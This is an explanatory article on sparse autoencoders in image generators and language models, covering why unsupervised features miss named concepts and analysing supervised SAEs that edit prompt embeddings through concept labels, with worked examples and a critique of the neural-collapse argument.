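# Supervised sparse autoencoders: training features on concept labels and editing images through them

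## Sparse autoencoders, image generators and the mismatch with human concepts

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that rewrites the internal numbers of a larger network as a short list of active features. Researchers attach SAEs to language models and image generators because the raw numbers are hard to interpret, as a single artificial neuron tends to respond to several unrelated things. Some SAE features correspond to things people have names for. In *Position* (2025), Peng, Movva and colleagues describe the best-known case, a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge that Anthropic found inside a language model. Strengthening this feature produced a chatbot that mentioned the bridge in every response.

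An ordinary SAE, however, learns without labels, so it may end up with no feature for blond hair or cats, or with one that covers both blond hair and something else. Supervised SAEs are trained with concept labels, which mark the concepts present in each example. Most work on them dates from 2025 and 2026. Much of it concerns image generators, where a feature that represented a single concept would let a user change only that concept in a picture, without changing the prompt.

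### How a sparse autoencoder works

When a network processes an input, each layer computes a vector of numbers, the layer's activation. Write x for one such activation. An SAE has an encoder, which turns x into a longer vector z, and a decoder, which tries to rebuild x from z:

z = ReLU(Ex + b)

x̂ = Dz + c

E and D are matrices, b and c are constant offsets, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each entry of z is called a latent and has its own column of D, which is a fixed direction. The decoder multiplies each direction by its latent's value and adds the result to the reconstruction. A latent and its direction are together called a feature.

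Training adjusts all four quantities to make a loss small:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(|z₁| + |z₂| + … + |zₘ|)

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is the L1 penalty, which is the sum of the latents' absolute values multiplied by λ. Designers want to limit the number of non-zero latents, but that count changes in jumps and provides no useful gradient for training, so they use the L1 sum instead. As Leask, Bussmann and colleagues explain in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025), the penalty also shrinks the values of useful latents, which makes reconstruction worse. A top-k SAE drops the penalty. It keeps the k largest latents for each input and sets the rest to zero.

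Suppose an activation x has two entries and an SAE has three latents, with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The encoder scores each latent by the dot product of its direction with x. For x = (1.2, 1.6), the scores are 1.2, 1.6 and 2.0. A top-k SAE with k = 1 keeps only the last, so z = (0, 0, 2), and the decoder reconstructs x exactly as 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.2, 1.6). The code (1.2, 1.6, 0) would also reconstruct x exactly, but its L1 penalty with λ = 0.1 is 0.28, against 0.20 for the single latent. The L1 penalty also causes shrinkage here. Lowering the single latent from 2 to 1.95 adds 0.0025 in squared error but reduces the penalty by 0.005, so the solution with the lowest total loss doesn't reconstruct x exactly.

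### Where an SAE fits in an image generator

A text-to-image diffusion model makes a picture by starting from random noise and removing it little by little. In training, it receives pictures mixed with varying amounts of noise and learns to remove the noise.

When someone types "an apple in a basket", a text encoder turns the words into a prompt embedding, a set of numbers that guides the image generation. Stable Diffusion 3.5 uses about 1.3 million of these numbers per prompt, according to El Harzli, Wallner and colleagues (2026), in *Supervised sparse auto-encoders for interpretable and compositional representations*. A second network, the denoiser, starts from random noise and uses the prompt embedding to estimate a slightly cleaner picture at each step, often for dozens of steps. In Stable Diffusion 1.4 and SDXL, the denoiser is a U-Net, a network that shrinks the picture to a coarse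 grid and expands it again. Stable Diffusion 3.5 uses a transformer instead. In all three models, the prompt enters through attention layers, which let each patch of the picture draw on the words. The denoiser works on a compressed version of the picture, which a decoder expands into pixels at the end.

An SAE can be placed at several points along this route. El Harzli and colleagues put theirs on the prompt embedding, before any denoising. In *One-Step is Enough*, Surkov, Wendler and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on the updates that transformer blocks make inside the U-Net of SDXL Turbo, which can produce a picture in one step. The same SAEs also worked on four-step SDXL Turbo and multi-step SDXL without retraining. In *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models*, Tinaz, Fabian and Soltanolkotabi (2025) chose three blocks at and around the narrowest point of Stable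 Diffusion 1.4's U-Net and three moments in a 50-step run (early, middle and late), and trained a separate SAE for each combination. UnCLIP, a generator that can start from an existing image instead of text, encodes the image with CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with captions. In *Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders*, Kulkarni, Weng and colleagues attached SAEs to CLIP's image encoder.

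A latent's possible meanings depend on where the SAE is placed in the image generator. A change to the prompt embedding acts before the picture has any layout. Inside the U-Net, the SAEs of Tinaz and colleagues read one position of the picture at a time, so an "apple" latent can be active in one corner and zero everywhere else. Before the first denoising step had finished, when the model's output still showed nothing recognisable, Tinaz and colleagues could already predict from the active latents roughly where each object would end up.

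### Why the latents need not match named concepts

Neither term of the loss depends on human concepts. Any code that rebuilds the activation with a low penalty is acceptable, and the code with the lowest penalty is often one that a person would not have chosen. In the three-latent example, the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8) could stand for "blue", "square" and "blue square". The penalty was lower for using the single "blue square" latent than for using "blue" and "square" together.

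Leask and colleagues make the same point with a slightly larger example. An SAE with one latent for each of three colours and three shapes needs six latents and activates two per picture. An SAE with nine latents can give each combination its own latent and activate only one per picture, which is sparser and reconstructs just as well. But the six separate latents are much better for someone who wants to turn a blue square red without changing its shape.

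Good reconstruction does not establish that an SAE has found the features that are really there. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built artificial activations from 3,200 known feature vectors in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time, and trained four SAE designs on them. In the more realistic version, with a few common features and many rare ones, all four designs explained about 71% of the variance. Three of them recovered only 7–9% of the true features, almost all of them the most frequent ones, while the top-k design recovered 43%.

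The same team then trained SAEs on real language models, with some parts frozen at random values or held close to them. These SAEs scored about as well as fully trained ones, with 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability and 0.73 against 0.72 for causal editing. A high score on the standard tests is therefore weak evidence that an SAE has found the network's own features, let alone features that match a user's concepts.

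One form of the mismatch is feature splitting, in which one concept is spread over several latents. Leask and colleagues cite a latent for base64, a way of writing binary data as text, which became three latents in a larger SAE, one each for letters, digits and encoded ASCII. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found an SAE with separate latents for words beginning with lowercase "l" and uppercase "L". They do not think this kind of splitting is much of a problem for interpretation, since both latents are easy to find. It is more of a problem for editing, because zeroing one latent leaves the other in place.

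Absorption is harder to notice. A latent that seems to track a general concept stays at zero on some examples of it, because a more specific latent fires instead and its direction includes the general concept's. In an SAE for Google's Gemma 2 language model, Chanin and colleagues found a latent that seemed to detect words that start with S. It worked on most such words but failed on "short", where a latent for that particular word fired instead. The direction of the "short" latent included a "starts with S" component. Zeroing this latent badly damaged the model's ability to name the word's first letter. After the team removed the "starts with S" component from the latent, zeroing it had almost no effect, so the model had been relying on that component to name the letter.

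The cause is again sparsity. When one concept implies another, a single latent can represent both, which avoids the sparsity penalty for activating a second. Chanin and colleagues proved that absorption lowers the loss in a simple hierarchy of this kind. They also found it in all of the hundreds of language-model SAEs they tested.

A feature is entangled when it mixes several concepts, so that changing one concept changes the others. The "blue square" latent and the "short" latent with its hidden first letter are both examples. El Harzli and colleagues cite entanglement as one reason for using labels.

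### Whether a larger SAE solves the problem

Leask and colleagues tested whether these problems disappear once an SAE is big enough. They trained SAEs with 768 to 98,304 latents on the small language model GPT-2 and moved latents from one SAE into another. Some latents from a larger SAE improved a smaller one's reconstruction, which means the smaller SAE had missed something altogether. Others duplicated what the smaller SAE already had, and made its reconstruction worse unless they replaced the corresponding latents.

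Larger SAEs had the opposite problem, because they contained latents that combined simpler ones. Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the decoder directions of an SAE with 49,152 latents, and many of those latents decomposed into simpler ones. A latent for Albert Einstein decomposed into latents for scientists, famous people, Germany and words starting with a capital E. The second SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, so these decompositions are rough. Still, since small SAEs were incomplete and large ones contained compounds, the team concluded that SAEs of different sizes do not share one set of units. They advised choosing the size that suits the task.

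In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) dispute how widely that conclusion applies. They trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on two large text-embedding models, and found that about 70% of the features in a 4,096-latent SAE had matches in every larger one. According to their theory, as SAEs grow, they recover a network's true features in order of how common those features are in the data, provided the designer sets the sparsity well. The theory also predicts that a broad feature that splits and disappears in a medium-sized SAE can return in a larger one, and they observed this in their experiments.

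This is encouraging for stability, at least for embedding models, but it helps less when someone is looking for a particular concept. If SAEs learn common features first, a rare concept may need an enormous SAE. The synthetic test by Korznikov and colleagues showed the same bias towards frequent features.

### How many concepts one SAE covers

To measure the gap directly, Kulkarni and colleagues trained an SAE with 65,536 latents on CLIP's image encoder, using photographs from ImageNet, a standard image-recognition dataset. They used a naming tool, CLIP-Dissect, to label each latent with the best-fitting concept from a list, then counted how many different concepts the latents covered.

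| Concept list | Concepts | Covered | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broden (visual attributes and objects) | 1,197 | 1,153 | 96.3% |
| VLG-CBM (related to ImageNet) | 4,729 | 3,445 | 72.8% |
| DECIDER (related to ImageNet) | 7,827 | 4,333 | 55.3% |
| Common English words, shorter list | 3,000 | 1,857 | 61.9% |
| Common English words, longer list | 20,000 | 5,596 | 28.0% |

The 28.0% figure makes the SAE look worse than it is, because many common English words name nothing visible and a latent can be given only one of several near-synonyms as its name. The ImageNet rows are stronger evidence of a mismatch. The SAE was trained on ImageNet photographs and had more than eight times as many latents as the DECIDER list has concepts, yet between 27% and 45% of the concepts on the two lists had no latent. The test is also lenient in one respect, because it counts a concept as found when its name is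 the best fit for a latent, even if the fit is poor. Kulkarni and colleagues respond by adding a separate module of labelled latents, partly because they also found that many latents with a clear name had little effect on a model's output.

### Two older methods that start from labels

A method that starts with the concept cannot miss it in this way. The simplest such method is the linear probe, a classifier that works on activations. Researchers collect activations from examples with and without a concept, then fit a weight vector w and an offset b, usually by logistic regression, so that w·x + b is positive for an activation x when the concept is present. Each concept needs its own labelled examples, but probes are accurate. When Chanin and colleagues tested SAE latents on recognising a word's first letter, no SAE matched the probes. However, a probe does not reconstruct the activation,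 so it doesn't show what else the activation contains. Its accuracy also doesn't show that the network uses the direction w.

Concept bottleneck models, which Koh and colleagues introduced in 2020, force predictions through named concepts. A network for identifying birds might first predict concepts from a fixed list, such as wing colour and beak shape. A final layer then picks the species from those predictions alone. A person can read the intermediate values, correct one and see how the answer changes. The designers write the list, so they can ensure that it includes the concepts they want. However, the model cannot discover concepts that nobody thought of, whereas an SAE is built to find such concepts. *Discover-then-Name* (2024) combines the two approaches. It trains an SAE on CLIP's image features without labels, names the latents by comparing them with CLIP's embeddings of a large vocabulary,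 and uses the named latents as the bottleneck of a classifier. The bottleneck still lacks any concept that the SAE did not learn.

### DeepMind's 2025 decision and the replies

In March 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced, in a post by Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, that it was giving fundamental SAE research lower priority. The team had compared SAEs with linear probes at detecting harmful intent in prompts to a chat model. The hard part of the test used new datasets and new jailbreaks, which are wordings designed to get round a model's refusals. The team had expected SAEs to do better than probes there, because a classifier built from a few meaningful latents should pick up fewer accidental patterns.

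Instead, ordinary linear probes were nearly perfect, even on the unfamiliar prompts. A single latent could not fit even the training examples. About twenty latents together fitted them and did well on similar data, but did distinctly worse on the unfamiliar prompts. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap. Probes on the SAE's reconstruction also did worse than probes on the original activation, which suggests that the SAE had discarded information relevant to the concept.

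The post gives this as one of several reasons. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) had compared SAE-based classifiers with simple baselines on 113 detection tasks and found no consistent advantage. Prompting and fine-tuning both beat SAEs on AxBench, a benchmark from Wu and colleagues for steering language models towards a concept. Attempts to use SAEs to make language models unlearn dangerous knowledge had also gone badly. Smith and colleagues listed unlearning in diffusion models among the few encouraging signs.

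In December 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* called SAEs a powerful tool for unsupervised discovery, but advised researchers who already know what they want to study to build a dataset for it instead. Google DeepMind, which published that piece, still released SAEs for every layer of the Gemma 3 models the same month (*Announcing Gemma Scope 2*). They were trained with a Matryoshka loss, which reduces absorption by making nested groups of latents each reconstruct the activation.

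In a reply to the post, Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher, argued that even an SAE that decomposed activations perfectly might not yield classifiers that generalise better than a probe, so the comparison is weak evidence of the decomposition's quality. Neel Nanda, who co-wrote the post, answered that the decision rested on all the disappointing results together, and that such a large gap still suggested the SAEs had failed to find the right concepts. A critical survey, *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), argues that the positive and negative findings on classification need not conflict, since the studies differ in how they select latents, combine words and choose baselines.

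Peng, Movva and colleagues accept the negative results but argue that they apply only to some tasks. They note that in every failed task, the researcher named the concept beforehand. They argue that SAEs do well when the task is to discover the concept, such as finding which properties of a headline predict clicks. This is a persuasive way to sort the evidence, but it is a problem for anyone who hopes to edit images with an SAE, because a user who wants blond hair has already named the concept.

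The most direct rebuttal uses labels. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, returned to AxBench with SAEs that other researchers had trained, but changed how they chose the latents. They took posts from Stack Exchange, a question-and-answer site where users tag their own questions, and measured how well each latent's activity matched each tag. They then kept the best matches among latents that also had a measurable effect on the model's output. Steering with these came close to LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning, but stayed below plain prompting. Part of the gain may come from tuning the steering strength separately for each latent, where Wu and colleagues had used one setting for all. Even so, better labels seem to have recovered much of the lost performance without any change to the SAEs, though labels applied after training cannot add a latent that the SAE never learned.

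## Fixing the sparse code in advance and learning only the decoder

Designers can ensure that an SAE has latents for a concept such as "blond hair" by reserving them before training. El Harzli and colleagues build their supervised sparse autoencoder (SSAE) on this idea. They list concepts, label each training prompt with the concepts it contains, and use these labels to decide which entries of the sparse code are zero. Training then learns only the non-zero values and the decoder.

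### How the labels determine the code

For a list of K concepts, such as "blond hair", "blue eyes", "on horseback" and "holding a gun", the code for one prompt has d × K entries, with a block of d latents for each concept. If the prompt contains concept k, that concept's block holds d trainable numbers, written yₖ; otherwise the block stays at zero throughout training.

All prompts that contain a concept have the same values in that concept's block. For example, "a blond girl on a boat" and "a blond girl at a bar" have identical "blond hair" blocks, even if the text encoder represents "blond" slightly differently in the two prompts.

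Let Y be the matrix whose columns are the codes of the n training prompts, and let X be the matrix whose columns are their prompt embeddings. The decoder is a matrix W₂. Training minimises

L = ‖X − W₂σ(Y)‖

where σ is ReLU. Gradient descent adjusts W₂ and the K blocks. The text encoder (a language model called T5) and the image generator stay frozen.

An ordinary SAE needs an encoder to decide which latents are active and how strongly. In the SSAE, the labels determine which blocks are active, and the values in those blocks are parameters that training adjusts directly, so it needs no encoder. It also needs no L1 penalty, because the labels already limit how many latents can be active. With 100 concepts and d = 10, a prompt that contains six concepts has at most 60 non-zero latents out of 1,000. Without the penalty, the SSAE avoids the shrinkage that L1 causes.

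El Harzli and colleagues trained their SSAE on about 1,500 prompts with d = 10, which took 12 minutes on one GPU. They edit a prompt by changing its column of Y. They zero a block to remove a concept, copy in a learned block to insert one, and do both to swap two concepts. The decoder then turns the edited column into a prompt embedding for the image generator.

Fixing the code in advance limits the SSAE to the concepts on the list. El Harzli and colleagues acknowledge that it cannot discover new ones and that writing the list by hand may not scale to thousands of attributes, although a language model could do some of this work. The SSAE also cannot encode an embedding it has not seen, so a user has to start from a training prompt or supply a list of concepts.

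### One vector per concept

The SSAE can be written in a much simpler form. El Harzli and colleagues do not derive this form, but it follows from their definitions in a few lines.

Split the decoder into K pieces, so that Vₖ contains the d columns that multiply concept k's block. ReLU leaves zeros at zero, so absent concepts add nothing to the output. A concept that is present always adds the same thing, because its block is the same in every prompt:

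uₖ = Vₖσ(yₖ)

This is one fixed vector, as long as a prompt embedding. The reconstruction of a prompt is the sum of uₖ over the concepts it contains. If U is the matrix with columns u₁ to u_K, and A is a table of zeros and ones that records which concepts each prompt contains, then

W₂σ(Y) = UA

Minimising L therefore means choosing U so that UA is as close as possible to X. This is ordinary least-squares regression, with the concept labels as inputs and the prompt embeddings as outputs. One matrix calculation could replace the training run, because the problem has an exact solution, U = XA⁺, where A⁺ is the pseudoinverse of A (a generalised inverse that exists for every matrix).

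The formula no longer contains the block size d. With d = 1, the block can be the number 1 and the single decoder column can be uₖ, so any uₖ is already possible. Suppose the best vector for "gun" is (5, 0, 1). An SSAE with d = 2 could produce it from the block (2, 1) and the decoder columns (1, 0, 0.5) and (3, 0, 0), since 2 × (1, 0, 0.5) + 1 × (3, 0, 0) = (5, 0, 1). With d = 1, the SSAE could use the block 1 and the column (5, 0, 1). At d = 10, each concept uses about 13 million decoder weights to specify a vector of 1.3 million numbers.

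El Harzli and colleagues found that their edits sometimes changed other parts of the picture, and proposed increasing both d and the number of prompts that show the concepts in different combinations. More combinations should help, and the next example shows why, but a larger d cannot improve the best fit because the set of possible reconstructions stays the same.

A larger d could still make training more reliable. If all the numbers in a block are negative, ReLU sets them to zero, so the concept adds nothing to the output and its block receives no gradient. If the starting values are random and equally likely to be positive or negative, this happens to half of all concepts at d = 1 and about one in a thousand at d = 10. Block size also affects how fast each uₖ changes, so runs with different block sizes may give different results if they stop early. A larger d would add flexibility if the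 numbers in a block could vary from prompt to prompt, but each concept uses the same block in every prompt.

### When embeddings add up

The SSAE can be accurate only if a prompt embedding is close to a sum of separate contributions from its concepts. In *Linear Spaces of Meanings*, Trager, Perera and colleagues (2023) found that CLIP's embeddings of phrases that combine, for example, an attribute and an object were often close to such sums. They also proved that, in a model like CLIP, the sum is exact only when the attribute and the object are statistically independent given any picture.

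One of the paper's examples shows where this can fail. "Green" contributes something different to "a green house" than to "a green car", because "a green house" also suggests a greenhouse. A single vector for "green" has to average the two contributions.

Word position is a further complication in the SSAE experiments, which use T5 embeddings. T5 produces a vector for each token (a word or piece of a word), and the prompt embedding keeps these vectors in order. "On horseback across a plain" is longer than "on a boat", so it shifts every later word to a different position. A fixed vector for "gun" cannot move with the word. Unless the wording of the prompts keeps the positions aligned, the vector can only put an average of the word's effects at each position.

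Also, the SSAE's output contains only the concept vectors, so two prompts with the same labels get the same reconstruction, even if their texts differ.

In *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025) had already used nearly the same regression on the language model GPT-2 Small. They gave it sentences such as "Anna and Tom went home, and Tom gave a key to", which should end with "Anna". They labelled each sentence with the recipient's name, the giver's name and the order in which the two names first appear, and approximated GPT-2's activations as an overall average plus one vector for each label.

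They tried two ways of computing the vectors. When the labels are statistically independent, they recommend averaging the activations for sentences with a given label and subtracting the overall average. When the labels are correlated, they recommend least squares on a table of zeros and ones, which they solve with the pseudoinverse. They point out that this second method has the same objective as an SAE with "hard-coded" sparsity.

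To change a name, Makelov and colleagues subtract the old name's vector from the original activation and add the new one's. This leaves everything that the labels do not describe in place, whereas the SSAE edits of El Harzli and colleagues replace the whole embedding with a reconstruction. Makelov and colleagues' vectors gave them precise control over the names and their order, and they used these vectors as the standard for judging unsupervised SAEs.

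The choice of labels made a large difference. When they instead labelled the first, second and third names in each sentence, which would seem just as natural to a person, the resulting vectors approximated GPT-2's behaviour poorly. The successful labels came from earlier research on how GPT-2 solves this task. Designers of an SSAE for prompt embeddings have no such guide, and a concept that is obvious to them may not correspond to a vector that combines additively with others in the embedding.

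### Which edits the training prompts determine

Even when embeddings add up perfectly, the training prompts may not determine every concept vector. For example, an embedding might have three numbers, one for wording that all prompts share, one for hair colour and one for the object in the person's hand. Suppose there are three training prompts and four concepts, and each prompt has exactly one hair colour and one object.

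| Prompt | Embedding | Blond | Brown | Gun | Coffee |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blond, gun | (10, 1, 1) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Brown, gun | (10, −1, 1) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Brown, coffee | (10, −1, −1) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The last four columns are the transpose of table A. Many sets of concept vectors reproduce all three embeddings exactly, including these four.

| Where the information sits | Blond | Brown | Gun | Coffee |
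|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared wording split evenly | (5, 1, 0) | (5, −1, 0) | (5, 0, 1) | (5, 0, −1) |
| Shared wording in the hair vectors | (10, 1, 0) | (10, −1, 0) | (0, 0, 1) | (0, 0, −1) |
| Shared wording in the object vectors | (0, 1, 0) | (0, −1, 0) | (10, 0, 1) | (10, 0, −1) |
| Even split, plus object information in the hair vectors | (5, 1, 3) | (5, −1, 3) | (5, 0, −2) | (5, 0, −4) |

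Each swap has the same effect in every row. Changing brown hair to blond adds (0, 2, 0), and changing the gun to coffee adds (0, 0, −2). Every row also gives (10, 1, −1) for blond hair with coffee, a combination missing from the training prompts. That value is correct if embeddings are additive.

Removing the gun from "blond, gun" leaves only the "blond" vector, which differs in every row. The result may keep all, half or none of the shared wording. In the last row, the removal raises the object number from 1 to 3, so by this measure the embedding becomes more gun-like. All four rows have zero training error, so they can't be ranked by loss.

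This happens because every prompt contains one hair colour and one object, so adding any vector v to both hair vectors and subtracting it from both object vectors leaves their sum unchanged. The difference between two hair colours or two objects also stays the same, but the effect of deleting an object without replacing it depends on v. If every prompt has exactly one member from each of G groups, at least G − 1 such vectors can be chosen freely.

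Swaps are safe only if the training prompts connect the alternatives. In the example, "brown, gun" shares an object with "blond, gun" and a hair colour with "brown, coffee". Without that prompt, blond would appear only with the gun and brown only with coffee. The regression could then move information between "blond" and "gun" without affecting "brown" and "coffee", so the swap from brown to blond would be undetermined too. Adding combinations of concepts therefore helps in a way that increasing d does not.

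Trager and colleagues proved the general version for embeddings that are exact sums of concept vectors. Differences between vectors in the same group are unique, but the individual vectors never are, so Trager and colleagues conclude that a vector has no meaning on its own. They make the vectors unique by adding a common vector u₀ and requiring the vectors in each group to sum to zero. In the example, this makes u₀ = (10, 0, 0), "blond" (0, 1, 0) and "gun" (0, 0, 1).

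Removing the gun then leaves (10, 1, 0), with the shared wording intact. This convention treats an empty hand as the average of holding a gun and holding a coffee. No training prompt had an empty hand, so the real embedding of "blond, no object" could be quite different.

If training included such a prompt, with embedding (10, 1, 0) for example, then "blond" would have to equal (10, 1, 0), and this would determine all the other vectors. Removing a concept is therefore well defined when some prompts include it and others omit it without a substitute, provided its presence does not depend entirely on other concepts.

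El Harzli and colleagues' SSAE has no bias term, so the concept vectors must account for any wording shared by all the prompts. Every starting prompt they print describes a girl with a gun in her hand, specifies her hair, eyes, location, T-shirt and headgear, and ends with "looking in front of her". If the whole training set named one option in each of these six groups, removing the gun would also remove an unknown portion of the common text. The printed removals look successful, which suggests either that the training set included prompts without an object or that training happened to reach one of the more harmless solutions.

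A harmless solution is quite plausible. Ordinary regression trained by gradient descent from zero reaches the solution with the smallest sum of squares, which in the example is the even split. With six groups of equal size, a removal would delete a sixth of the shared wording. The SSAE starts from random values and multiplies W₂ by the learned blocks, so it may not reach the same solution. Subtracting the average embedding before training, as Makelov and colleagues do, would stop removals from deleting shared wording, but it would not determine where "no object" lies relative to the listed objects.

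### The argument from neural collapse

El Harzli and colleagues give a theoretical reason to expect the SSAE to keep concepts apart. They named the theory in the title of the first version of their paper, *Supervised sparse auto-encoders as unconstrained feature models for semantic composition* (2026).

The theory comes from research on classifiers. In 2020, Papyan, Han and Donoho kept training image classifiers long after they stopped making mistakes on the training data. In the last layer before the output, the activations for all pictures of one class converged to a single point. The classes' points spread out as evenly as possible, so with three classes they lay 120 degrees apart around their common average. The output weights for each class lined up with that class's point. The researchers named this pattern neural collapse.

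*Neural collapse with unconstrained features* (Mixon, Parshall and Pi, 2020) proposed the unconstrained feature model to explain neural collapse. A large network can produce almost any activations for its training examples, so the model leaves out the earlier layers and treats the last activations as free variables, which gradient descent adjusts together with the output weights. The model cannot classify new images because nothing connects the activations to the input. For years it served only as a theoretical tool.

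El Harzli and colleagues noticed that this disadvantage matters little for an autoencoder. Its output is supposed to equal its input, so training on the outputs alone loses no information. They argue that if gradient descent spreads out free activations in the unconstrained feature model, it should also make the blocks of different concepts j and k nearly uncorrelated (⟨yⱼ, yₖ⟩ ≈ 0). They expect this to reduce interference when a user combines concepts.

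The closest theorem is in *Extended Unconstrained Features Model for Exploring Deep Neural Collapse* (Tirer and Bruna, 2022), which the SSAE paper cites. It analyses squared error with a single layer of output weights. The best class activations are exactly orthogonal if the model has no bias term, and form the evenly spread pattern of neural collapse if it has a free one. The SSAE also uses squared error and one layer of weights with no bias.

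However, Tirer and Bruna's theorem requires a penalty on the size of both the weights and the activations, and the SSAE loss has none. They note that without a penalty, infinitely many solutions are equally good, and gradient descent from a random start typically ends at one that has not collapsed. Mixon and colleagues observed collapse without a penalty in a small model with three classes and three examples of each, but only as the starting values approached zero.

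*Deep Neural Collapse Is Provably Optimal for the Deep Unconstrained Features Model* (Súkeník, Mondelli and Lampert, 2023), which El Harzli and colleagues also cite, extends the theory to any number of layers, but only for two classes and again with penalties on all the weights. *Neural Collapse versus Low-rank Bias* (Súkeník, Lampert and Mondelli, 2024) reports that with more than two layers or two classes, the penalties favour solutions of lower rank than neural collapse, so collapse is no longer optimal in that model. This matters little for the SSAE, which has one decoder layer, but it counts against treating neat geometry as a general result of training. *Neural Collapse is Globally Optimal in Deep Regularized ResNets and Transformers* (2025) gives a more favourable result for deep networks, but it also assumes penalties, as its title indicates.

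Experiments on real networks support this. Zhao, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizer Choice Matters for the Emergence of Neural Collapse*, ran about 3,900 trainings, mostly of image classifiers, and found that collapse required weight decay, which shrinks the weights a little at each step. Collapse often appeared with the optimiser Adam but not with its variant AdamW, which applies weight decay separately from the gradient. Zhao and colleagues mention one exception, a simplified model that collapsed without weight decay, but other researchers have linked such results to cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, whereas the SSAE uses squared error.

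### Why the theory fits regression less well

The missing penalty would be easy to add. A larger obstacle is that the theory is about classification, where each example has one label and the target is a vector with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere. Targets for different labels are therefore orthogonal, and the activations take on the same symmetry. An SSAE instead has several concepts per prompt, and its targets are embeddings whose geometry comes from the text encoder.

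*The Prevalence of Neural Collapse in Neural Multivariate Regression* (Andriopoulos, Dong and colleagues, 2024) studies neural collapse with continuous targets. The team trained networks on six datasets, covering tasks such as robot movement, driving and estimating people's ages from photographs. The last-layer activations collapsed to a space with as many dimensions as the target when training used even a small amount of weight decay, but not when it used none. The team also proved matching results for an unconstrained feature model.

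In their model, the angles between the output weights depend on how the targets vary together. If two targets are uncorrelated, their weight vectors are orthogonal, but correlated targets generally produce other angles. Regression therefore reproduces the correlations in the data, which makes it less likely that training will separate two concepts whose embeddings overlap.

Even this theorem does not cover the SSAE, because it assumes that the target has no more dimensions than the activation that predicts it and that the target's covariance matrix has full rank. The SSAE predicts about 1.3 million numbers from a much shorter code, and 1,500 prompts cannot give a full-rank covariance matrix in 1.3 million dimensions. *Deep Neural Regression Collapse* (2026) also found collapse in earlier layers of regression networks, but notes that nobody has established whether it is optimal with several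 targets.

The SSAE also differs from an unconstrained feature model, in which each training example has its own free activation. In that model, the convergence of examples of one class to the same point is a result of the theory. The SSAE forces all examples of a concept to share a block, so this part of neural collapse is true by construction. The only open question is how the blocks of different concepts relate to one another.

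### Why decorrelated blocks would not help

The answer to that question has no effect on the output. Suppose d = 2 and training has given "blond hair" and "gun" the same block, (1, 0). The dot product of the two blocks is 1, so they are as correlated as they can be. Changing the "gun" block to (0, 1) and swapping its two decoder columns reduces the dot product to 0, but the vector for "gun" stays the same, and so does every embedding that the SSAE can produce.

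This works because the two blocks never share decoder columns. The first number in the "blond hair" block is unrelated to the first number in the "gun" block, so the dot product of the two blocks measures nothing about the concepts. In the full code, the blocks occupy different entries, so they are orthogonal before training starts. Some of the numbers in the dot product may not reach the decoder, since ReLU discards the negative ones.

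The decoded vectors uₖ need not be orthogonal either, although an argument about them would be stronger because they do affect the output. In the even split from the example, "blond" is (5, 1, 0) and "gun" is (5, 0, 1). The cosine of the angle between them is 25/26, or about 0.96, because both contain half of the shared wording. Although they are almost parallel, swapping either one changes only the intended number.

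Interference comes from training data in which concepts occur together. If every blond person in the training prompts had blue eyes and nobody else did, the regression could fit the data equally well with eye colour encoded in either the hair vector or the eye vector. Changing the hair might then change the eyes, whatever the angle between the two vectors. Varied prompts prevent this more reliably than any tendency of gradient descent does.

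### Adding an encoder

El Harzli and colleagues also describe an SSAE with an encoder, which would accept embeddings from outside the training set. The encoder f turns an embedding into d × K numbers. A mask M, made of zeros and ones, then removes the blocks of absent concepts, and the loss becomes

L = ‖X − W₂[f(X) ⊙ M]‖

where ⊙ multiplies matching entries. They did not train this version, for lack of computing power, and list that among the paper's limitations.

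In training, the mask comes from the concept labels. A new embedding has no labels, and El Harzli and colleagues do not explain how to obtain its mask. Leaving the mask out would not work. The encoder's output has no effect on the loss wherever the mask is zero, so the encoder never learns to output zero for an absent concept. Given a picture of an unarmed person, it could put any numbers in the "gun" block.

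For a prompt embedding, the easiest way to get the labels is from the prompt, using a keyword search or a language model. If the SSAE were attached to an activation inside the denoiser, the prompt would be less reliable, since the generator might have left out part of it or added things it didn't mention. A separate classifier for each concept, such as a linear probe, could supply the mask instead, but its mistakes would carry over to the code. If the probe missed a gun, the SSAE would set the "gun" block to zero, leaving the user nothing to edit.

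The encoder would also weaken the guarantee that a block represents only its own concept. Without an encoder, the "blond hair" block cannot contain information about a person's T-shirt, because the block is identical in every prompt with blond hair. An encoder takes the whole embedding as input and can give the block different values for different prompts. If storing the T-shirt's colour in the block improved the reconstruction, training would encourage the encoder to do so. Increasing d would now have an effect, but it would make more room for unrelated information as well as for shades of blond.

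With only 1,500 training prompts, this is a serious risk. A linear encoder with 1.3 million inputs can map each of 1,500 embeddings to any code, as long as none of the embeddings is a weighted sum of the others. Training could then give every prompt its own values, with the labels controlling only which blocks were available. A loss term that trained the encoder to predict the mask would remove the need for labels at test time, but it would not keep unrelated information out of the active blocks.

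## Retraining a sparse autoencoder so that each concept has one latent

The SSAE has to describe a whole prompt embedding using the concepts on its list. Other methods keep the ordinary SAE, with its encoder and thousands of latents, and apply labels to only a few latents. Researchers first train the SAE without labels until it reconstructs activations well, then continue training with extra losses that tie each labelled concept to one latent. The remaining latents represent everything else.

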